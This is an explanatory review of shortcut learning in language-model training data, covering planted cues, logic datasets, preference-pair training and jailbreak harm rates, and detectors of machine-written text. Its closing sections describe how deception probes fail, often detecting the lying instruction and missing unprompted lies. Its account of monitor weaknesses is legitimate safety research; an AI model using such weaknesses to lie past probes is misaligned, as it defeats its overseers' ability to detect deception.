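In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted cues in a dataset of positive and negative film reviews. For one cue, Singh put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Singh varied the share of training reviews that carried the cue and tested two small language models on unaltered reviews. With no cue in training, Llama 3.2 1B classified 93.2% of them correctly and Gemma 3 1B 91.8%. When 99% of the training reviews carried the cue, these scores fell to 49.0% and 60.2%.

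These percentages are not comparable with those in the table above. Singh's cue was never wrong where it appeared, and the remaining 1% of reviews lacked it. Only those reviews required the models to learn sentiment.

Another cue was just as predictive but reduced accuracy less. Singh put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. With this cue in 99% of the training reviews, Gemma still classified 84.2% of the unaltered reviews correctly. Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower without the prefix than with it, compared with 51 points for the capitals. A cue's accuracy on the training data therefore does not determine how much a model relies on it. The figures are uncertain because Singh used a single random seed. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training reviews, Llama scored 69.6% with the capitals, well above 49.0%.

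A generative classifier, like the n-gram source test, picks the label that makes the text most probable. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that such a classifier can be more prone to shortcuts than an ordinary one. Some researchers have suggested the opposite, since a generative classifier has to model the whole text and so might be less likely to settle on one easy feature. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues compared a generative network with an ordinary classifier of nearly the same size on artificial data in which a cue matched the label 90% of the time. The generative network did worse when the cue no longer helped. They suggest this is because it must reproduce everything that goes with a label, including the cue, while an ordinary classifier can ignore features it does not need.

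They found a similar pattern in text after having a language model rewrite film reviews. Positive reviews were mostly in youth slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English, with the styles reversed for 10%. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of style and sentiment was near zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2 and about 27% for an ordinary classifier built on BERT. GPT-2 and BERT also differ in design and earlier training, so the artificial data provides a cleaner comparison. Generative models did better when they read the text before predicting the label as the next word.

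### When the start of an answer gives away the rest

Part of an answer can also act as a cue for the rest of it, even if every example in the corpus is correct and comes from the same source. Language models write one token at a time. In the usual training method, *teacher forcing*, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Outside training, it predicts from the earlier tokens it wrote itself.

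*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a path-finding task on which this method fails. Each problem describes a star-shaped network, with several arms running out from a centre. The model receives the network's connections in random order, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that end.

Suppose the centre is 17 and the two arms are 17–4–52–31 and 17–88–9–60. The goal is 31, so the correct path is 17, 4, 52, 31.

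| Step to predict | Correct steps already shown | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17 | Trace the path back from 31 |
| 52 | 17, 4 | Find the connection that starts at 4 |
| 31 | 17, 4, 52 | Find the connection that starts at 52 |

Only the first step requires planning, because two connections start at 17. A model can predict each later step by looking up a single connection. If it guesses the first step and looks up the rest, it gets 83% of the steps right during training but finds only half of the paths when it has to write them itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup rule the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse.

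Once the model has learned this rule, it can learn to plan only from the first step. To get that step right, it has to chain several lookups, working backwards from the goal. A chain with one wrong lookup usually ends in the wrong place, so a partly correct method does not lower the loss. If the chain had five steps and each had ten candidate operations, the model would have to search 10⁵ (100,000) combinations. This argument assumes that partly correct chains give no useful signal.

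Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two Transformers (the design behind most language models) and a Mamba model, which has a different design, on 200,000 networks. The models reproduced the training paths perfectly. On new networks of the same shape, they were right about as often as random guessing among the arms, for example 20% of the time with five arms. To check that the models used the lookup rule, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step. For most network shapes, the models then followed the arm containing that step to its end nearly every time, even when it led away from the goal.

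Two changes to the training helped. Bachmann and Nagarajan first replaced the correct earlier steps with an uninformative placeholder, so that the model could not look up the next connection. In most cases, the models then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier networks they solved new problems. Bachmann and Nagarajan also had the model write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, which makes every step a simple lookup. Even models trained from scratch learned the task this way.

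The success with reversed paths shows that the models could learn the necessary lookups. But reversal also removes the need to plan, so this success does not prove that the lookup rule caused the original failure. The placeholder experiment tests the cause more directly because it keeps the first step just as hard, but it worked only in some settings.

Later papers study the same task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that models fail even on networks with only two short arms, and that the placeholder method does not work consistently. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) says that models of this kind can represent a solution, but leaves open whether they can learn one through teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) notes that a mistake at the hard early step can cause further errors, because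 outside training the model must build on its own output.

An auditor can look for this kind of shortcut by testing how well a simple rule predicts each step of an answer from the steps before it. Comparing sources cannot reveal the shortcut, because all the examples come from one source. If the rule fails at only one or two steps, those steps may be the only part of the data from which a model can learn planning. This is not always a problem, since in the toy corpus the model should learn to work out each total from the line before.

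### A cue that comes from logic itself

The way a builder samples problems can create a cue even when the templates contain no telltale wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed this with SimpleLogic, a collection of generated logic problems. Each problem lists some facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement follows from them. For example, if Alice is happy and all happy people are kind, then Alice is kind. The problems use a fixed template and up to 30 adjectives, and need at most six steps of reasoning.

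Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem. They then trained BERT normally on problems from two generators. The *rules-first* generator draws random facts and rules, then computes whether the statement follows from them. The *labels-first* generator assigns true or false to each statement, then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Both can produce every problem in the collection, but with different frequencies. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on about half a million problems from one generator.

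| Training problems | Test problems | No reasoning steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic are the same for both generators, so a model that had learned them would do well on all four rows. Training BERT on both kinds of problem did not solve this. It scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the same mixture, but 55.2% after Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first generator.

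One of the cues was the number of rules in a problem. Among rules-first problems, the statement was provable in 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so the answer tends to be true more often in problems with more rules. On the problems with 80 rules, counting the rules alone reduces the loss from 1 bit to 0.38 bits.

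To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which about half of the statements followed at each number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original model scored 95.5% on ordinary data and 88.3% on balanced data. They attribute the whole drop to the cue, but the balanced problems may also be harder. A model trained on the balanced data scored 94.4% on it and 97.0% on the ordinary data. This 2.6-point gap suggests that difficulty could explain part of the original model's 7.2-point drop.

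Training on the balanced data raised the score on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which supports the view that the cue had limited the model's performance. But the model was still far from fully solving these problems, and other cues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules.

The number of problems a builder has to generate grows quickly as she removes more cues at once. When a problem has 15 facts, the answer is true 90.8% of the time. This rises to 97.5% if the average rule length also falls in a narrow range, and to 99.1% if the problem also has 58 rules. To get equal numbers of true and false answers when only 2.5% are false, she has to generate 20 times as many problems as she keeps. When only 0.9% are false, she has to generate about 56 times as many.

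These experiments used BERT, which answers in a single pass, so they do not show how a current model that writes out its reasoning would perform. The number of rules would still correlate with the answer in the data, whatever model a builder trained on it.

### When a model can predict the wrong answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) examines whether a language model comes to prefer correct solutions when its training corpus mixes them with false ones and doesn't mark which is which.

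Measuring this preference is harder than it looks. Suppose a corpus gives the product of 7 and 8 as 56 half the time, and otherwise as one of ten wrong numbers chosen at random. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies gives 56 a probability of 50% and each wrong number 5%. It appears to favour 56 by ten to one over any single wrong number, but it has no preference for correct answers as a group. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the false ones that the generator could have produced:

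share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every false answer)

A model that reproduces the frequencies has a share of 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. This is the null value, the share we would expect if training creates no preference. It is 50% regardless of the number of false answers.

To test whether it matters if a model can predict the false answers, Krestnikov built several versions of a corpus in which each text was equally likely to contain a correct or a false solution. In three versions, the false answer was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In the simplest, the last digit of one number in the problem selected the table entry. For example, if a final 7 selected "add 3", the false product of 12 and 7 would be 87 instead of 84. Other versions used the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn, or chose the false answer in a different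 way.

The results below are for models with 474 million parameters, tested on new problems.

| How the corpus chose the false answer | Correct share against all false answers | Correct share against the chosen false answer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | – |
| By the sum of all the numbers (the models did not learn this) | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
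| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| By one last digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

The correct answer did slightly better than the null value against random errors, but worse when one last digit determined the false answer. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with shares of 54% to 57% for random errors and 43% to 45% for the one-digit rule. The last digit makes the false answer predictable, but it does not indicate whether a solution is correct, because every problem is equally likely to appear with a correct or a false one.

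The last column mainly measures how well the models had learned the rule for choosing false answers. A model that cannot predict which of ten false answers will appear divides their probability among them, so the correct answer is easily the most probable. For the rules that use the table, a model that had learned nothing about the choice would score about 91%. The score of 65.1% therefore shows that the models had partly learned the one-digit rule.

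The models also still gave more probability to the correct answer than to the false one that the rule selected. The figures of 43.4% and 65.1% together imply that the selected false answer received roughly 23% of the total probability, and the other false answers, which the corpus would not have used for that problem, received about 33%.

The low share could therefore mean either that the models moved towards the false rule or that they became less sure of the correct arithmetic. A model that has not learned to multiply would also fall below 50%, even if it tended to prefer correct answers. Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the models, so we cannot tell from the saved results which explanation is right. The two corpora also contained different problems, so one may have taught the arithmetic better than the other. Krestnikov proposes repeating the experiment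 with the same problems in both corpora and recording the full probabilities.

The current version of the paper withdraws three claims made in the first. One was that models filter out a set of false rules more strongly when the set takes longer to describe. This seemed true because the correct answer's success against a single false answer rose from 47% to 79% when Krestnikov went from one false rule to two. That rise came from dividing the false probability among more answers. The correct answer's share against all false answers was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two.

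Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that correct answers do worse than chance against a single consistent false rule. The false answers in that experiment were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. The third claim was that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size. The paper's main corpus contains every problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. On that corpus, the preference appeared at 86 million parameters, with a share of 59.0% against random errors, but not in the three smaller models.

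When a single false rule applied to every problem of a type, the correct share was close to 50% at most sizes. In one experiment, however, a rule that altered only the first multiplication in a derivation gave a correct share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. A builder who includes faulty solutions should still check whether the errors follow a pattern, because the models in these experiments did not reliably reject consistent errors.

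### Preference pairs from different models

Companies often train chat models on pairs of responses, with one marked as better. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a copy of the model from before this training. As this relative increase, the pair's margin, grows, the pair contributes less to the gradient, just as a confidently classified example does. If the two responses come from different models, style alone may create a large margin.

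Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this with six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the same 10,000 safety-related prompts but varied where the responses came from. In one method, GPT-4o's response was always chosen and the model's own rejected. In another, the model wrote several responses itself, and a *reward model* (a program trained to score responses) picked the best and the worst. They then gave the trained models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table shows how often the models gave a fully harmful answer.

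| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Larger open model chosen, own rejected | Best and worst from 11 models | Best and worst from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 33% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 62% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 29% |

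On average, models trained on GPT-4o's responses gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 14% for models trained on self-generated pairs. Scores on five general benchmarks hardly differed, so a builder who checked only those would have missed the problem.

A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the models' own almost perfectly, while the chosen and rejected responses from a single model overlapped. The loss also fell close to zero within a few steps of training on the GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly on self-generated pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what makes a response safe.

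That explanation fits the loss argument, but the two methods differ in more than the source of the responses. The reward model picked the better of the self-generated responses, whereas GPT-4o's response was chosen automatically, whether or not it was safer. The method that picked from 11 models also used a reward model, so it is a fairer comparison. It led to harmful answers 22% of the time on average, which is much closer to 14%. With only 100 requests per model, some of the individual differences could be due to chance.

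The results also depend on how Wang and colleagues counted a harmful answer. Their second measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrases. By this measure, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against models trained on self-generated pairs and 36% of the time against those trained on responses from 11 models. The mixed pool did at least as well as self-generated pairs for each of the six models. The measure is crude, since an answer can be harmless without containing a refusal, but this result weakens the claim that self-generated pairs are always safest. On both measures, always choosing GPT-4o's response was worse on average than using self-generated pairs.

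The link with separability is only a correlation, because Wang and colleagues compared different datasets and did not vary how easily a classifier could separate the same responses. Models did best when the classifier was moderately successful at telling chosen from rejected responses, and worse when the two were very easy or very hard to tell apart. A model may learn little about safety from a pair of nearly identical responses. Low separability alone therefore does not make a corpus useful, even if drawing both responses from one source removes some cues.

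Wang and colleagues also did not identify which cue the models had learned. They tried to remove three likely cues from pairs that combined human-chosen responses with a model's own. Before these changes, the model gave harmful answers to 51% of requests. This rate was 49% after they evened out the responses' average length, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched how relevant the responses were to the prompt. The responses may have differed in a subtler way, as the fake-news articles did after Verma deleted 1,000 words, or the problem may have had another cause.

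### Whether generated data strengthens an existing shortcut

A model that already relies on a shortcut may repeat the pattern in the data it generates, and another model trained on that data could then rely on the shortcut more strongly. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected this but did not find it consistently.

Zhang and Pavlick studied the *lexical overlap* shortcut in natural language inference, in which a model assumes entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The shortcut fails on pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse". They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B to classify examples from MultiNLI and another copy to write new ones. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 generated examples and tested it on HANS, a dataset designed to expose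 the shortcut.

They repeated this with six classifiers that had already been trained on different amounts of MultiNLI. The predicted pattern, with HANS scores falling as MultiNLI scores rose, appeared only in the classifier that had started with 20,000 examples. Another classifier, which had been trained on nearly all of MultiNLI, also lost accuracy on HANS, but unevenly. In most settings, further training on human-written examples helped more or did less harm than training on generated ones.

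Zhang and Pavlick also found that the overlap was more common in the generated examples, appearing in about 1.5% of them compared with 0.6% of the original ones. But it was hardly more reliable as a sign of entailment. Among the examples with full overlap, 92% of the generated ones were labelled as entailment, compared with 90% of the originals.

For comparison, they selected generated examples so that every entailment had full overlap and no other example did. After training on this set, the classifier's accuracy on HANS pairs with overlap but no entailment dropped towards zero. The loss argument plausibly explains the difference. In the ordinary generated data, the shortcut could lower the loss on only 1.5% of the examples, while in the selected set it identified every entailment.

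## Testing whether a trained model uses the cue

If a simple predictor can separate the sources, a cue is available, but a model trained on the corpus may not use it. Preprocessing may remove the cue, or the model may have already learned the intended mechanism from earlier training, so that the cue adds little. Training favours cues that are easy to learn, but an auditor still has to test a particular model to find out what it has learned.

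One test is a counterfactual edit, which changes the cue in a test example but not the correct answer. In the toy corpus, the auditor could take unreliable derivations that end with "so we get" and change the phrase to "so we have". The arithmetic is still wrong, so a model that checks it will give the same answers. If the model now calls many of these derivations reliable, it was using the phrase. She should also try a *placebo*, an edit of the same kind that leaves the cue alone, such as changing "then we get" to "then we have" in the fourth line. Some models change their answers after any edit, and the placebo shows how often that happens.

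The auditor can also train a second copy of the model on a matched control corpus. To build this corpus, she generates the derivations again, keeping their number and difficulty the same but making "so we get" equally common in both halves. She then tests both models on derivations in which the phrase points to the wrong label. If the model trained on the original corpus makes more mistakes, the cue is the likely reason.

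Editing the cue takes less work than building a control corpus, but it requires the researcher to know what the cue is and to be able to change it separately from everything else. A control corpus can remove differences she cannot name, for example by using one program to rewrite every text. But rewriting can make the task harder or easier, which makes the comparison unfair.

### A perfect cue that one model did not use

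An experiment with sound recordings shows why the test is necessary. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. For each sound, they built a dataset in which every clip of that sound, and no other clip, also contained a second sound, such as laughter behind applause. The second sound therefore identified the class perfectly. In the matched control dataset, no clip contained the second sound. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all other sounds, so guessing would score 0.5.

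| Target sound and cue | Trained with cue, tested with it | Trained with cue, tested without it | Control model, tested with cue | Control model, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
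| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

Four of the five models did significantly worse once the cue was gone. The dog model did not, even though its cue was just as reliable in training. Bolaños and colleagues do not explain the exception.

The measure of how much each model relied on the cue was its own drop in score without it, but the control models help to interpret that drop. The bird model's score fell by 0.176 on clips without wind. The control model had no reason to rely on wind, but its score also fell by 0.083, so those clips were probably harder anyway. For applause, the control model did better on clips without laughter, so the applause model's drop of 0.075 probably understates how much it relied on laughter. Each test set had only about 50 clips per class, so these are rough estimates.

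### The double space in human abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy used both kinds of test on detectors of machine-written text. They first audited ten collections of scientific documents from six public benchmarks with a logistic regression on 27 surface features, including sentence length, punctuation rates and the number of line breaks. The regression's macro-F1 was between 0.833 and 0.997.

On the three collections of abstracts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, four formatting features alone gave an AUROC of 0.943 or more. The line breaks described earlier gave the human abstracts a median line length of 76 characters, compared with about 480 for the machine-written ones. In two of the collections, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written abstracts, so a rule that calls an abstract human if it contains a double space is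 right 99% of the time. In a later collection, the double-space difference disappeared, but 90.6% of the human abstracts still contained line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine-written ones.

To test whether detectors use this formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy reformatted machine-written documents to match human-written ones. Their program collapsed all line breaks and repeated spaces into single spaces and straightened the quotation marks and dashes. It then added line breaks at lengths drawn from the human documents, and inserted double spaces and curly quotes as often as they appeared in those documents. The researchers confirmed that every letter and digit was unchanged. For the placebo, the program followed the same steps but took the line lengths and the rates of double spaces and curly quotes from the machine-written documents.

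They summarise the result in an *Artifact Reliance Score* (ARS). Let *T* be the set of machine-written documents that a detector originally classifies correctly, and let *D* be its decision. For a document *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the version with human formatting and *m*(*x*) the placebo version. Then

ARS = (number of *x* in *T* with *D*(*h*(*x*)) = human) / (number of documents in *T*)

ARS_placebo = (number of *x* in *T* with *D*(*m*(*x*)) = human) / (number of documents in *T*)

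ARS_net = ARS − ARS_placebo

For example, if human formatting reverses 60 of 100 correct decisions and the placebo reverses 10, the net score is 0.5.

The score uses only documents that the detector classified correctly, and a poor detector may be correct mainly on those with typical machine formatting. The edit changes these documents the most, which would inflate the score. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore also measured how far the edit lowered the detector's machine score, a number from 0 to 1, across all the machine-written documents. They then subtracted the drop under the placebo. The table gives averages over the three arXiv collections for three public detectors.

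| Detector | Machine-written abstracts it recognised before the edit | ARS_net | Net drop in machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector, released with a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers | 37.6% | 0.485 | 0.225 |
| OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 | 43.7% | 0.307 | 0.132 |
| RADAR, trained against a program that paraphrases text | 27.4% | 0.115 | −0.004 |

The HC3 detector depended heavily on formatting. After subtracting the placebo's effect, the edit reversed 42–58% of its correct decisions in the individual collections. The paper's abstract gives this as 20–27%, but in the results those figures are the drop in the average machine score. RADAR's results show why the change in average score is also useful. Its ARS_net of 0.115 suggests some reliance on formatting, but its average score over all the documents hardly changed.

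### A collection with the cue reversed

IDMGSP, one of the ten collections, provides a good check on this method because its formatting difference runs the other way. Line breaks appear in 24% of its machine-written introductions to scientific papers and in none of the human-written ones. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, then on these texts the placebo should fool it more often than the human formatting does.

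As predicted, machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, while human formatting reversed 7.9%, giving an ARS_net of −0.339. Using only correctly classified documents would bias the score upward, so it could not explain this negative result. The edit had no detectable effect on another collection, CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same formatting.

The detectors used the cue in only one direction. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave human documents machine formatting, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions. Line breaks led the HC3 detector to classify a text as human, but their absence did not lead it to classify a text as machine-written. An auditor who had edited only the human documents would have concluded that none of the detectors used the cue.

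None of the three detectors had been trained on these collections, so they must have learned to use the cue from other data. The edits therefore show that the detectors use the cue, but not that a model trained on these collections would learn to use it.

### The same cue in two models

Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained detectors on the collections to find out what models learn from them. They used two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. RoBERTa's tokens preserve line breaks and repeated spaces, but DeBERTa's do not, so DeBERTa receives the same input whether or not the formatting has been evened out.

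| Collection | 27 surface features | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

These are macro-F1 scores on new abstracts from the same collection. The simple predictor's score is a good guide to RoBERTa's score but a poor guide to DeBERTa's. RoBERTa is mostly better than DeBERTa at detecting line breaks, but someone comparing the two models on these benchmarks could easily conclude that it is much better at recognising machine-written prose.

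Evening out the formatting before training removes the cue from each collection. After this change, the detectors trained on arXiv abstracts did much better on collections without the formatting difference, gaining between 0.197 and 0.411 in macro-F1. On new abstracts from their own collections, they lost 0.225 on average, roughly what the cue had added to their scores. Evening out the formatting made almost no difference on collections that had no such cue. CHEAT, for example, went from 0.958 to 0.964. This suggests that the gains came from removing the cue rather than from a general benefit of tidier text.

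Across all ten collections, the gap between RoBERTa's score on its own collection and its score on the others shrank from 0.320 to 0.216. Most of that reduction came from lower scores on the detectors' own collections. The detectors generalised only slightly better, with scores on other collections rising by 0.030.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested whether the simple audit could have predicted these results. The 27-feature predictor's score on a collection correlated closely with the HC3 detector's ARS_net on that collection (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that both rank the collections in the same order). Part of that correlation is built in, because the edit changes more where the formatting differs more. The predictor's score did not help predict how badly a detector trained on one collection would do on the others (a correlation of −0.16). Both correlations are imprecise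 because there were only ten collections.

### Human answers among generated ones

Xin also asked whether a model uses a difference that a classifier can detect, and concluded that it does not. The difference was the weak one described earlier, between human-written right options and generated wrong ones in GooseReason-0.7M (AUROC 0.562).

Xin built a control corpus by having another language model rewrite every option, right or wrong. The model paraphrased the mathematics and science options. In code, it changed only variable names, formatting and comments, because a wrong option may differ from the right one by a single symbol, and a paraphrase could have fixed the mistake.

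Xin then trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on the original questions and another on the rewritten ones. Xin used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, and rewarded both copies for choosing the right letter. Xin tested them on three versions of 900 new questions: one unmodified, one with every option rewritten, and one with every option rewritten except a single wrong one. The *exploitation gap* is the accuracy on the second version minus the accuracy on the third.

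| Training corpus | Unmodified questions | All options rewritten | One wrong option in its original wording | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 0.021 |
| Control | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 0.027 |

Xin expected a model that had learned to prefer authentic text to choose the restored option more often and so have a larger gap. The model trained on the original corpus had the smaller gap, and Xin concludes that the difference between human and generated text was detectable but that the model did not use it.

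### Whether the test could have found the shortcut

The third version is flawed because all four options are machine-written. The restored option has its original wording, but a language model wrote that wording, so a model that prefers human text has no human-written option to choose. In the original corpus, text from this generator was always wrong, so a model that had learned to recognise it would avoid the restored option. This would raise the model's accuracy and make the gap smaller or even negative. The restored option might still look slightly more human than the paraphrases, since it has passed through only one model, so it is unclear which way the shortcut would move the gap.

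A better test would put human text in a wrong option, such as a sentence from another document on the same subject. Xin's figures also allow a more direct comparison. Rewriting all the options removes any advantage from recognising the human one, so a model that relied on this advantage should lose more accuracy between the first version and the second than a model that didn't. The model trained on the original corpus lost 7.1 percentage points and the control model lost 6.6. The difference supports Xin's conclusion but is too uncertain to settle it.

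Each model also trained for only 60 steps with eight answers per step, so it could have seen at most 480 of its 3,000 training questions. Xin limited each reply to 16 tokens, which left no room to reason before answering. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Both models scored below that on the rewritten questions, and they scored only 15.3% and 16.7% on the unmodified mathematics questions. One possible reason is that some replies did not contain a valid letter. Because the models learned so little about the task, they may also have learned little about its shortcuts.

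The results are also imprecise. The difference between the two gaps is −0.006, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.05 if we treat the four accuracies behind the gaps as independent. The true interval is probably narrower because both models answered the same questions. But it does not include variation between training runs, since Xin trained each model only once. A difference several times as large as the one observed could have gone undetected. The results vary by subject as well. Xin writes that the control model's gap was at least as large as the other model's on code and science, but on science it was smaller (0.050 compared with 0.063).

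Xin acknowledges that the training was short and that there was only one run, and describes the result as evidence that there is no shortcut a model readily learns. This claim is still slightly too strong, because a model that had learned the shortcut might not have favored the restored option.

### Why the score on code fell below chance

One of Xin's classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.416 on code, which should also be checked. The test had tens of thousands of options, so the score is too far below 0.5 to be explained by noise or by the lack of signal that Xin suggests.

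Xin may have fitted a single classifier to all three subjects and then scored it on each one separately. Xin reports results "overall and per domain", which fits this reading, but does not say how many classifiers there were. A single classifier could have learned from mathematics and science that, say, rare words point to the human option. If rare words point to a generated option in code, that classifier would rank the code options in the wrong order, but a model trained only on the code questions could still learn the reversed cue.

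The below-chance score could also come from how the data was split into training and test sets. Xin does not mention keeping all the options of a question in the same set. Suppose the right option of a code question is in the test set and its three wrong options are in the training set. All four have nearly the same surface features, so a flexible classifier will label the right option as wrong. This is the problem with "carrots" described earlier, and it would be worse here because the options are so similar. It could also explain why only the classifier built from decision trees fell below chance. Decision trees can memorise small ranges of values, but logistic regression, which scored 0.503, cannot.

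Refitting the classifier on the code questions alone, with all of a question's options on the same side of the split, would show which explanation is right. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would mean that the code questions contain a cue, while one near 0.5 would mean that these features cannot separate the options.

### Lie detectors that learn the instructions

Generated training data can also make tools for monitoring models unreliable, including *probes*. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. To train a probe to detect lies, researchers usually instruct a model to answer some questions honestly and others falsely, and the probe learns to tell the two sets apart. The instruction is then a cue, because it differs between the sets whether or not the model lies.

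In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes of this kind on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. On ordinary test examples, each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. This is a counterfactual edit, since the style doesn't affect whether an answer is a lie. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the model with 4 billion parameters and to 0.485 for the largest, with 27 billion.

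Probes trained with four of the styles added to their data averaged 0.979 on the other four styles for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the entire collapse. However, the new probe for the largest model also took its input from a different layer, one of the model's successive stages of computation. At that layer, a probe trained without any added styles averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, compared with 0.485 at the original layer. Most of the recovery for the largest model therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied styles added 0.062.

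The improved probes may still be detecting the instruction. The model gave the correct answer in 29–41% of the examples in which Kumar had told it to lie, and the original probes scored these examples just as highly as the real lies. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.998 when it failed to lie and 1.000 when it succeeded. Kumar accepts that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt, and that adding styles may only have made them better at recognising it. Such a probe could help detect when somebody has told a model to lie, but it could miss a model that lies without being told.

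### Separating a lie from its prompt

An edit that keeps the prompt the same and changes only the answer can separate these explanations. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this with role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant, even if it fit the character.

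The researchers first tested published probes on each answer with its original prompt. In this setup, as in the training data of many probes, the prompt alone is enough to tell which answers are false. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed. In a third test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it. For example, the task was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows the AUROC of three published probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

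| How the probe's builders made its training data | Original prompts | Same prompt for both answers | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, followed by the same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive, then the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
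| New probe, trained partly on instructions to give the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes did well only when the prompt revealed the answer. The third was trained on pairs with identical prompts, and its score hardly changed when von Klinski and colleagues removed that cue. But on the test with the formatting rule, it ranked nearly every correct answer as more dishonest than the false one. In ordinary training data, a dishonest answer usually also breaks some instruction or principle, so a probe can learn to detect disobedience rather than dishonesty.

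To train their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which following the instructions meant giving the wrong answer. As they acknowledge, the new probe's perfect score on the formatting test is not surprising, because they had designed the training data to remove obedience as a cue. The role-play result is better evidence, since the probe had not trained on those characters.

A probe can pass the tests for known cues and still fail. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and on tests for two other suspected cues, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Its scores must have followed some other cue.

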